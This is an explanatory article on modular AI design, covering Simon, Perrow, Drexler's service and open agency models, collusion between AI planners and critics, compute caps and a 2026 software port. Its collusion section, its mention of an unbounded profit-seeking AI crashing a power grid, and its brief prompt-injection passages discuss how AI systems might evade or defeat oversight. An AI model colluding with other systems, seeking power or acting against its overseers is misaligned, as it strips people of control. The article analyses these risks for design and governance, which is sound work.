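# Modular, open and defensible AI systems in health, security and governance

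## What modular, open and defensible mean, and how division can limit failure

A modular AI system divides its work among several parts, each with a defined task and limited access to the rest. Some researchers and advocates propose such systems as an alternative to the general agent, a single AI system that plans and acts by itself across open-ended tasks. They hope modular systems can do most of what a general agent could, from medical diagnosis to software repair, while limiting the damage from any single fault or attack. Many of them also want the parts open to outside inspection, so that people who depend on a system can find out what it did and who is responsible for it. The argument for division and the main objection to it both began outside AI, decades ago.

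### Modules, interfaces and orchestrators

A module is a part of a system that has a defined task and that other parts can reach only through its interface, the agreed form for sending requests or data between parts. In an online shop, for example, the payment module accepts an order number, an amount and a code that stands for the customer's card, and returns either "paid" or "declined". The shop can change its payment company without changing the catalogue code. A bug in the catalogue module can put the wrong photograph next to a product, but it cannot copy customers' card details, because the interface provides no way to request them. The catalogue can still send a wrong price, which the payment module will charge, because the interface restricts the kind of data that passes through it but does not ensure that the data are correct.

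The orchestrator is the program or model that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In the shop, this is the checkout program, which looks up the stock, takes the payment and notifies the warehouse, always in that order. In AI systems, a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) often does this job and chooses the next module as it goes. If such an orchestrator can reach every module and act on any result without approval, it is hard to distinguish from a general agent with good tools. The number of modules therefore matters less than what the orchestrator is allowed to do. A bounded service is a module consisting of an AI system that delivers a set result within limits on resources and time.

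Suppose the shop adds an AI system that reads complaints, decides whether to give refunds and pays them. Its designers can divide the system in three ways, all of which would look the same in a diagram with three boxes.

- By role: one model does all three jobs, each time with different instructions. This is cheap and keeps each job simple, but if the model misreads a certain kind of complaint as a reader, it will probably misread it again as a reviewer.
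- By model: a different model does each job. That helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which is a matter for measurement.
- By authority: each part has different access. The part that reads complaints cannot move money, and the part that moves money accepts only an order number and a sum no larger than the original price.

Only division by authority limits what a part can do once it has gone wrong or an outsider has taken it over, though it does not make mistakes less frequent. The underlying rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each part gets only the access its task requires. A system can use any combination of the three divisions, and readers cannot tell from the label "multi-agent" which ones its builders chose.

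### Senses of open and defensible

"Open" can refer to the code, the weights, the protocols or the records. Open code lets outsiders see how the parts connect, but not what a trained model will do with a given input. Open weights are published model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital can then run the model on its own machines, but a stranger can also strip out its safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. Open protocols are published interfaces that let one supplier's module replace another's. Records open to audit let an inspector reconstruct what the system did on a particular day. A system can have one kind of openness without the others. A company may keep its weights secret and still connect its model through an open protocol, while a model with open weights may run in a clinic that keeps no usable log.

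"Defensible" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that a system resists attack, so that anyone who tries to subvert it fails or gains little. It may mean that a technology favours defence over offence once many people have it, including enemies. A program that finds flaws in software could meet the first definition but not the second if it were very hard to hijack but helped attackers as much as defenders. "Defensible" may also mean that someone can justify the system's conduct to an auditor, with evidence of what it did, on what grounds and with whose approval. Being both open and defensible is harder than it sounds, because secrecy sometimes helps a system resist attack but nearly always makes its conduct harder to justify.

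### Simon's watchmakers

The classic argument for building systems from parts comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on.

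Simon then estimated how much longer Tempus takes, assuming a 1% chance of interruption for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 44 times in a million attempts, and Hora finishes a ten-part assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. Tempus's attempts are therefore some 20,000 times less likely to succeed. Tempus also loses 100 parts' work on average at each interruption and Hora about five, a ratio of 20. However, Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, ten larger, one final), while Tempus has to complete one. Simon multiplied 20,000 by 20, divided by 111, and concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

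Simon's shortcut overstates Tempus's disadvantage by about a factor of two. If p is the chance of interruption each time a part is added, completing an unbroken run of n parts takes an average of ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p additions. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions and Hora about 1,170 for his 111 runs, a ratio nearer 2,000. Simon counts five parts per attempt for Hora, although nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. The factor of two doesn't change the conclusion, and Simon himself warned against taking the estimate seriously. The ratio is large because the average grows exponentially with the length of the run, and Tempus needs a run of 1,000 without interruption while Hora never needs one longer than ten.

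In the parable, both men notice at once when an assembly has fallen apart. They might not notice a wrong part that happened to fit, and it would go into the finished watch. Another of Simon's examples comes closer to that problem. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. The safe has ten dials in both cases, so division alone does not shorten the search. The click does, because it reliably shows that one part is right before the others are. In AI work, a passing software test is somewhat like a click, but a paragraph's fluency does not reliably show that its content is right.

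Simon also described when a system can be divided into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in an aggregate way. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and poor partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If temperatures are uneven at first, each room becomes nearly uniform after several hours, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

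Walls like those in the building can delay a failure's spread, but somebody still has to act during that delay to contain it. Simon also noted an exception in his own field: an economy is nearly decomposable by industry, except that household consumption has strong links to almost everything. An orchestrator has a similar position in a modular AI system because every module sends it results.

### Perrow's accidents

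In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. In a complex system, the parts share locations, supplies and controls, feed back into each other, and give operators only indirect signs of their state. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to heat another is complex in this sense. A tightly coupled process allows no delay, follows one fixed order and has little slack, while a loosely coupled one leaves room to pause, substitute or go back.

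The two properties vary separately. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so a failure is easy to understand and hard to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In these systems, small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

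Perrow's main case was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where over half of the core melted in 1979. Four things failed, three of which had failed before and one of which was a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one failure alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. In his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow concluded that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. *Accidents, Normal* reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan later extended the point to redundancy, arguing that spare parts and backups may do more harm than good.

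Medicine is partly exposed to the kind of accidents Perrow describes. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on the book from a US government patient safety site, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. The same AI module may therefore pose a greater risk on a ward that cannot wait a day for a second opinion than in a clinic that can.

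Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. By his own account, the best-known accidents in the years after his book, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, resulted from large, avoidable mistakes, and none was truly a system accident. He also conceded that the computer date change in 2000 went better than his theory might have led people to fear. Many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than many had thought.

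Still, Perrow's theory helps identify what a module boundary has to achieve. Two AI modules that read the same documents and write to the same memory are complex in Perrow's sense, even if a diagram shows them as separate. If the orchestrator sends payments or prescriptions the moment a result arrives, the system is also tightly coupled. Perrow's remedies include decoupling. For example, he saw no engineering need to store spent fuel on top of a reactor. Perrow came to this advice by studying accidents, while Simon came to it by studying how stable complex systems form. Both would put boundaries where modules interact least, and allow time between one module's output and the next module's action.

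Orchestrators face a dilemma that Perrow left unresolved. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only people at the top see the whole system and there is no time to confer. But complexity calls for local control, because only the people near a fault can make sense of it. Perrow found no clear way to have both without a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency.

### The arithmetic of chains and checks

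If a task has n necessary steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With twenty steps at 98% each, that probability is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a check after every step catches three quarters of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the probability that the whole task succeeds rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%.

That second figure assumes that someone or something repairs every error the check catches, that the check doesn't spoil correct work, and that its catch rate holds at every step. A model that checks its own output may miss exactly the errors it tends to make. At a catch rate of one half, the total is only 82%.

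Often a check can stop the work but cannot repair it. The system then still completes the task correctly 67% of the time, halts 26% of the time, and finishes with an unnoticed error 7% of the time. Without the check, it would finish with an unnoticed error 33% of the time. For a hospital, halting may be better than having no check, provided that someone is there to take over the halted cases.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the chain formula to language models to estimate how long a task they can finish at a given success rate. Solving pⁿ = 0.5, for a 50% success rate, gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%, so at high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. But the paper also found that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over a long task, and that they sometimes correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026),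 a survey of agents on long tasks, therefore treats independent compounding as "a useful null model". It expects runs that either go well or derail badly rather than a smooth decline, with a trigger that nobody can yet predict.

That pattern would arise if errors caused further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowers its later accuracy. It also cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Much of the remaining evidence is observational, so harder tasks may account for part of the association between earlier and later errors. The paper models a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often detection returns a contaminated run to the clean state.

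This is a better argument for modules than the formula alone. An interface is a natural place to check for contamination, and a module that starts fresh from a checked input does not carry earlier contamination forward. *LEAD* (2026) goes further, calling decomposition a prerequisite for stable execution over long tasks. Its tests use algorithmic and puzzle tasks with simple steps, where Simon's conditions hold best, so the result may not carry over to work whose parts are harder to separate or check.

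### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundant parts do the same job side by side, so one can fail without the system failing. If three parts each fail 5% of the time, independently, all three fail together in one case in 8,000 (0.05³).

Engineers rarely trust such a number, because several parts can fail at once for one shared reason, which is called a common-cause failure. They usually correct for this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Beta is the fraction of a part's failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause makes every part fail. If each part fails in 5% of cases and beta is one tenth, shared causes make all three parts fail in 0.5% of cases. Independent failures of all three add only about 0.009% (0.045³). The total is still about 0.5%, some 40 times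 the figure calculated by assuming that all failures are independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three parts fail | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.26% | 21 |
| 10% | 0.51% | 41 |

A beta of 10% is high by industrial standards. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the units that process signals and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores behind these values look arbitrary. Even a beta of 1% makes joint failure five times as frequent as it would be if the parts failed independently. Extra copies do not help much. With a beta of 10%, a fourth part would cut the independent term to almost nothing but leave the shared 0.5% unchanged.

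The calculation also assumes that one working part is enough. This is true of a set of shut-off valves, where closing any one stops the flow. The assumption is a poor fit for three AI models that answer a medical question, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one and the system has to go with the majority. The system then fails if at least two models are wrong, which happens in about 0.7% of cases if their errors are independent and about 1.1% if beta is 0.1. The shared cause increases failures by a smaller proportion here, but only because voting gave less protection to begin with.

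Parts fail together because of something they share. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, this is usually the same design, software, staff, procedures, interface or location. The list applies to AI with little change, since two modules may use the same model, models with similar training data, or the same retrieved document. Engineers respond by separating the parts, making them different from each other and simplifying the design, though some industries avoid diversity because mixed equipment is more complex and makes maintenance errors more likely.

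None of these values of beta comes from AI systems, and even one measured on AI systems would be misleading under attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the data a system reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can put the same text in front of every copy of a model, and if it works on one copy, it will probably work on the rest. Their failures then share a cause that the attacker created deliberately.

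## Drexler's proposal: general capability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI could become generally capable without anyone building a general agent. He expected a growing stock of services, each with a limited job, that together could do anything useful such an agent could do. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. By contrast, AI risk researchers at the time commonly pictured a single system that pursues its own goals in the world and improves itself until nobody can stop it.

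The model is partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler thought developers were already building AI this way, and he urged them to continue because he considered it safer and no less efficient. The advice may still be good even if the forecast proves wrong and developers turn to general agents.

### Services that develop services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Services use other services. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers relies on separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what the passengers mean. Most of the services he had in mind are bounded.

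No fixed set of services is general, because clients keep asking for new things. Drexler divides the work of meeting a new request into familiar tasks: finding out what the client wants, designing a system, training it, testing it, deploying it and correcting it based on experience. If AI systems can do all of these, they can offer the development of new services as a service. Drexler equated general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop capabilities. The services have this ability collectively, and no single one needs to have it.

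Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan. A general agent would study the scans and add that skill to its others. In Drexler's model, development services build a separate scan reader. The scan reader cannot build anything, and the services that built it do not have to change themselves. When the product is better AI, better training methods lead to better development services, which lead to still better methods, so progress can compound without any system rewriting its own code. Drexler therefore saw little reason to accept the difficulty and risk of building every ability into one agent.

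Products do not have to learn while they are in use. A thousand cars gather driving experience a thousand times faster than one car. The manufacturer can pool their data, train new software centrally and test it before any car receives it.

Drexler also had to explain why a very capable service would not start seeking power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Drexler accepted this for goals of indefinite scope and duration. But Bostrom had also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler pointed out that this includes goals that are soon finished. A system that has to translate one sentence quickly and cheaply gains nothing by acquiring a power station. Translation was his favourite example because it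 benefits from very broad knowledge of the world, even though the system only takes in text and produces text.

A task can be unbounded even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an agent trying to play the best possible chess could use all the resources it could reach as chess-playing machinery. A chess service stays harmless because it has limited time and hardware. Somebody has to set and enforce those limits from outside, and they matter more as the service becomes more capable.

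### Building a factory with an open agency

In 2023, when large language models could already do many jobs, Drexler recast his proposal as the open agency model. An open agency is an organisation of AI systems and people in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose a plan, and further systems carry out and check the work. He thought single agents were fine for tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or playing a board game. Open agencies suit long projects that combine many skills, such as his example of building a factory. The description below follows his steps with invented details.

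Suppose a company wants a heat pump factory within two years for $200 million. It gives this goal to several planning models and asks each for several plans. One plan is to convert a warehouse, another is to build from scratch beside a port, and a third is to buy most parts and only assemble them. The goal is part of the prompt, so the company can change it by writing a new prompt. The company will discard most of the plans, and a model whose plans are rejected has no further role.

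Other models then look for flaws. One examines the cash flow, another checks the flood maps, and a third assesses whether the local grid can supply enough power. They can do this only because the planners must write their plans down, whereas a single agent might keep its plan in a form nobody can read. Drexler added that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. A clear plan may still leave something out, which is one reason to have several critics.

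The company's directors compare the surviving plans and choose the port. The critics can tell them that the site floods about once in fifty years, but not how much risk the company should accept to open six months earlier.

Separate systems carry out the plan, each with its own task, budget, deadline and authority. The purchasing system can order steel from approved suppliers up to $12 million, but it cannot sign a lease or raise its own limit. The scheduling system can book contractors but cannot pay them.

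A monitoring system compares the plan with bank records and site surveys rather than with progress reports from the systems doing the work. In the seventh month it finds that the foundations have cost 30% more than planned. It has no power to change the plan, so it alerts the directors, who ask the planning models for new proposals that fit the remaining money and time. The critics examine these in turn. The original plan scheduled such reviews, so changing course does not require overpowering a system committed to the old plan.

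Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (winter 2025–26) restated the model by analogy with human institutions. No one person understood everything about the spacecraft that reached the Moon. Institutions got the work done through delegation, accountability and review, without controlling what their staff thought or wanted. Drexler expected AI systems to fit these roles better than people do, because people bring their own ambitions. The comparison is fair, but companies organised this way have also hidden defects for years, so an open agency needs monitors that do not report to the units they watch.

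Drexler's open agency model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and large, highly capable models could fill every role. His emphasis was different in 2019, when he found it implausible that training a single system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. The open agency model does not depend on whether he was right about that.

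### Why collusion might be fragile

Planners and critics are no protection if they collude against the people they work for. Some researchers had argued that highly capable systems would do this, so nobody could safely use one to check another. Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that designers can change.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few | many |
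| If one system refuses | the others can still succeed | the scheme fails |
| Likeness | shared histories and aims | different histories, opposed aims |
| Decisions | repeated and visible to all | made once and mostly unseen |
| Knowledge of the situation | common to all | limited and uneven |

Drexler argued that ordinary good design favours the conditions that hinder collusion. Several competing planners give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Developers can run fixed copies of a model that remember nothing from one problem to the next, and give each copy only the information it needs for its task.

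Even without collusion, critics that are too alike can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of catching a serious flaw in a plan. All five will miss it about 3% of the time if they are independent (0.5⁵), but they may all miss it nearly half the time if they are copies of one model given the same documents.

Letting any one critic reject a plan also makes it more likely that sound plans will be rejected. If each of the five critics independently condemns a sound plan one time in ten, at least one will do so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Someone then has to judge whether the critics are right, and that judge comes close to being a critical component, although *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a structure so robust that it has none.

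Copies without memory suit separate questions, but long projects need records. A factory takes two years to build, and a monitor cannot spot a slow overrun without records of earlier work. The company can keep these records itself and show each system only the part it needs. If all the systems read and write one shared log, they make repeated decisions that they can all see, which can help them collude.

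Drexler also considered the worst case, in which systems are so capable that they infer one another's existence from limited evidence and coordinate without communicating. He answered that such systems would also infer the existence of critics and judges unlike themselves, and would conclude that deception was risky or hopeless. This argument holds only if the critics and judges really are different. Drexler claimed that designers can prevent collusion, so a case in which agents did coordinate is evidence against his claim only to the extent that their designers had tried to prevent it.

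### The case for specialised systems

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defends bounded systems on grounds of auditing and security. It calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. By this definition, a recommendation system with trillions of parameters is specialised if users can only ask it to recommend content.

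Their best example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have studied it thoroughly for decades, and nearly all complex modern software relies on it. Nobody could examine a system with thousands of uses so completely. A well-defined task also makes least privilege easier to apply. A trained model usually needs only its input and some computing hardware, so its operators can deny it access to the internet, the file system and the webcam. Even with these limits, an attacker can use a model to spread a worm if a company sends out the model's email replies without checking them.

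El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that larger models are easier to attack. The leading method of protecting privacy adds noise to every parameter during training, so it reduces accuracy more in models with more parameters. With many parameters, even honest data points lie far apart, which makes an attacker's false data harder to detect. Longer inputs leave more room for text that bypasses a model's safeguards. These are arguments against size and mixed training data, not against generality as they define it. A huge model behind a narrow interface keeps most of these weaknesses. An open agency that puts the same huge model in every role would be easier to audit and could apply least privilege, but the model itself would be as easy to poison as before.

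The best statistical argument for generality is Stein's paradox. When estimating three or more unrelated quantities, a method that uses all the data together can have a lower total expected error than separate estimates, whatever the true values are, though individual estimates may get worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, when some may be private or planted. These are good reasons to accept some loss of performance for specialisation, but they do not show that specialised systems perform better, and the paper accepts that larger models trained on more data have performed spectacularly.

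Specialisation can also go too far. A tool that fits one setting perfectly may fail in any other, and software can divide work into parts too fine for people to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask who, or what further algorithm, decides what each part specialises in. Drexler's critics had raised much the same problem.

### Whether agents would win anyway

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will defeat any attempt to keep AI passive. He opposes the proposal to confine AI to tasks such as classification and prediction and have people approve and carry out every action. He expects such tools to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, because he regards every problem as one of learning by trial which actions work best. An agent can choose and run its next experiment and learn from the result at once, while a tool has to wait for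 someone to run the experiment.

This is a strong argument against purely passive tools, but Drexler's services are not all passive. A self-driving car acts thousands of times on a journey without asking anyone. Drexler treated learning by trial and error as one way to build services, and car software, which is trained centrally, shows how a developer can learn from action without letting each product change itself. He also distinguished tactics from strategy. In markets and on battlefields, speed is a reason to hand tactical control to machines. He thought leaders had little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because these allow more time and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate the advice they receive. Drexler thus concedes to Gwern many of the tasks where speed matters, and his reply holds for strategy only as long as people can still tell good advice from bad.

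Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He still expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system.

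Ngo doubted that complex work always splits into parts. Writing his comments, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would understand an idea and another write about it. He had no objection to modules themselves, but he opposed requiring that people be able to specify or understand each one, because systems that learn their own internal structure already did better. He added that if many services need the same abilities, it will be more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system.

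The open agency model accommodates much of this objection by letting one large model understand the idea and write the essay. The agency divides only the surrounding work, such as choosing the topic, checking the claims and deciding whether to publish. The objection still applies where boundaries between systems split the work itself, for example when a purchasing system is never given the architect's reason for wanting a particular steel.

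Ngo next worried about the overseer that combines the modules, which raises the problem of the powerful orchestrator again. To assign modules to unfamiliar tasks, it would need broad knowledge and long-term planning, and if it had goals of its own, it could use the modules to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which would turn the disagreement into one about efficiency. In the factory, the directors and a fixed procedure do much of the overseer's job. This is practical for a few large decisions a year, but much less so for hundreds an hour.

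Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once the executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's way of carrying it out. The company may then merge its narrow systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value, an unbounded goal. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's point about strategy helps less here, because an executive who cannot improve on the advice may not be able to evaluate it either. People would still have a reason to choose the company's aims, since how much risk to accept is not only a question of skill, but under competition even that choice could put the company at a disadvantage.

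Ngo also thought that unified agents, once built, would eventually overtake systems of services, and that research should concentrate on agents even though services were less likely to cause a catastrophe. He pointed out that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points of risk, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes 4.5. The argument holds if the two kinds of research are about equally productive, and Ngo was less sure of this claim than of his others.

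Some people will want agents even if services are good enough for nearly everything. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists this first among the questions on which he says little. Drexler did write in 2019 that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that someone would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it. Advanced services would make building one easier, since they could help with the design. He also saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

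Drexler lists other risks in the same report. Services could help criminals as readily as anyone else, disrupt jobs and military security, and please people while harming them, as addictive games already do. Connected services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, which is related to what later writers call patchwork AGI. People might also deliberately set an adaptive system to make as much money as possible. Drexler imagined such a system, with access to the internet and other AI services, betting that share prices will fall and then crashing a power grid.

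Drexler wanted the world to have defences in place before dangerous agents appear, in the form of security services strong enough to contain them. In 2023 he added that this might require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve. His model makes dangerous agents less necessary, but it leaves governments and defenders to stop those that people build anyway.

### The Bun port

A 2026 software project offers a test of the forecast. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main language of web pages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He was tired of worrying about crashes, and Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of the memory errors that cause them. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic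 bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's product.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner spent about three hours before the rewrite discussing with Claude how to carry patterns in the Zig code over to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. About 50 workflows then carried out the rewrite. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) picked out the trial runs and the adversarial review, in which the model looks for faults in code. Later that month, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

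Much of this resembles an open agency. A person set the goal, a written plan came before the code, and the work went through trials and hostile review. Drexler forecast this structure well. But he had also expected developers to build broad abilities by combining specialised components, and here one general model filled the different roles. That fits his open agency model of 2023 better than his report of 2019. One project cannot show what most developers do, and the company behind this one has good reason to use its own general model.

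Porting software also suits this method unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, and the compiler checks the new code independently of the model that wrote it. For errors the compiler can detect, this check is similar to the click in Simon's safe. A factory has no compiler, so its critics would have to find many more errors themselves, and shared blind spots would do more harm.

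The speed of the work somewhat supports Ngo's worry about people leaving the loop. Willison remarked that Sumner, who had been promising his account since 9 May, took significantly longer to publish it than to finish the rewrite. At that pace, a person can choose the method and judge the tests but probably cannot assess every change. Giving one model separate roles also provides little protection against prompt injection, for example through a comment planted in the code.

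## Two scenarios for 2035: tool AI and decentralised defence

Drexler left governments and defenders to deal with any dangerous general agents that people built against his advice. Others have since suggested two ways to do this. Advocates of tool AI want capable systems to stay under human direction, and would use the law to limit their autonomy, generality or both. Advocates of d/acc want to speed up technologies that favour defence without centralising power, so that people are better protected even if some dangerous systems escape every limit.

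Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for 2035, one based on tool AI and the other on decentralised defence (d/acc), for the Foresight Institute's 2025 project *AI Pathways*. They interviewed researchers, technologists and decision-makers, then revised the reports over several rounds of comments. Thirteen people contributed to each scenario, and nobody contributed to both. In *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the Foresight Institute presented the scenarios as plausible futures for others to criticise, not as predictions. Anthony Aguirre contributed to the tool AI scenario and Vitalik Buterin to the d/acc one. Each had already defended the same idea in a long essay, so agreement between a scenario and the matching essay is weak support for either.

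In the tool AI scenario, controllable and often narrow systems speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Petrini and Erkers explore whether such systems could bring many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Poverty remains a problem. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay citizens a dividend to spread the gains.

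In the d/acc scenario, communities run their own solar panels and batteries, selling services to the electricity grid in normal times and disconnecting from it when it fails. Local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, companies, open-source projects and prediction markets, where people bet on whether a claim will prove true. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post liked the idea of serving the grid instead of leaving it, but thought that batteries were far too expensive for storing several days' power and that farming under artificial light was too inefficient.

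The project also posted questions about milestones in both scenarios on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A $5,000 prize, which closed in November 2025, was for the best comments rather than the most accurate forecasts. According to the Foresight Institute, people can submit forecasts until 2030, five years before the scenarios end.

### Which systems Aguirre would prohibit

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He considers a system most dangerous when it has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Systems that lack at least one can be tools.

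| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding program in an auction | yes | no | no |
| Small language model | no | yes | no |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | no | no | yes |
| Self-driving car | yes | no | yes |
| Limited personal assistant | yes | yes | no |
| Program that only answers questions, on any subject | no | yes | yes |
| AGI | yes | yes | yes |

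Aguirre wants to rule out superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by capping the computing power any system may use. He would ban AGI unless its developer first showed that it was safe and controllable. He expects heavy liability and strict licensing to deter companies from trying to build AGI before they can show this.

The last two rows of the table differ less than they appear to, because a short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step, carrying out that step and reporting the result back. Aguirre acknowledges this difficulty and suggests training models to be poor at planning or to avoid questions about what to do. That would make them less useful, for example to a doctor asking which drug to give.

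A system can also be dangerous without being general or autonomous. Aguirre would put an expert virology model under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. His three properties are therefore a better guide to the risk of losing control of a system than to the risk of someone misusing it.

Aguirre cites Drexler's AI services as a way to get general capability without AGI. He wants composite systems in which no single part comes close to AGI and people can follow how the parts work together. The whole system would be general and highly capable but, he hopes, strictly controllable. As in Drexler's model, control depends on how much the orchestrator may do without approval, so a licensing authority would have to examine the assembled system as well as its parts.

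Aguirre asks that any remaining autonomy come with a guarantee, which he defines as a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as always allowing a person to shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Proving that a large neural network will give safe medical advice is much harder, partly because someone must first define "safe" precisely enough to prove it.

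In "Engineering the future", the ninth chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tool AI. Medical researchers would use AI to speed up their work. Governments would fund AI that rewrites existing software so that its security can be proved. Other tools would trace public claims back to the original data, or help groups agree on joint action when moving first would put any member at a disadvantage. He admits that cures would take longer and that this is a real loss, but argues that humanity can wait for AGI and still enjoy nearly all of its benefits later. People who die during the wait from diseases AGI could have cured would miss those benefits, so the argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the delay reduces that likelihood.

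### Computing caps and liability

Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing, which inspectors can measure far more easily than intelligence. Aguirre measures it in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal points. He would have developers report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The caps would initially be 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He roughly equates the reporting speed to about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips answering requests, so the speed cap would equal around 100,000 chips. When he wrote in March 2025, no model had reached the cap on total computing.

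Governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain, because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre would also build controls into the chips themselves, much as a phone maker can lock a stolen phone:

- A chip could run only for a licensed amount of computing and then need a new licence.
- It could refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
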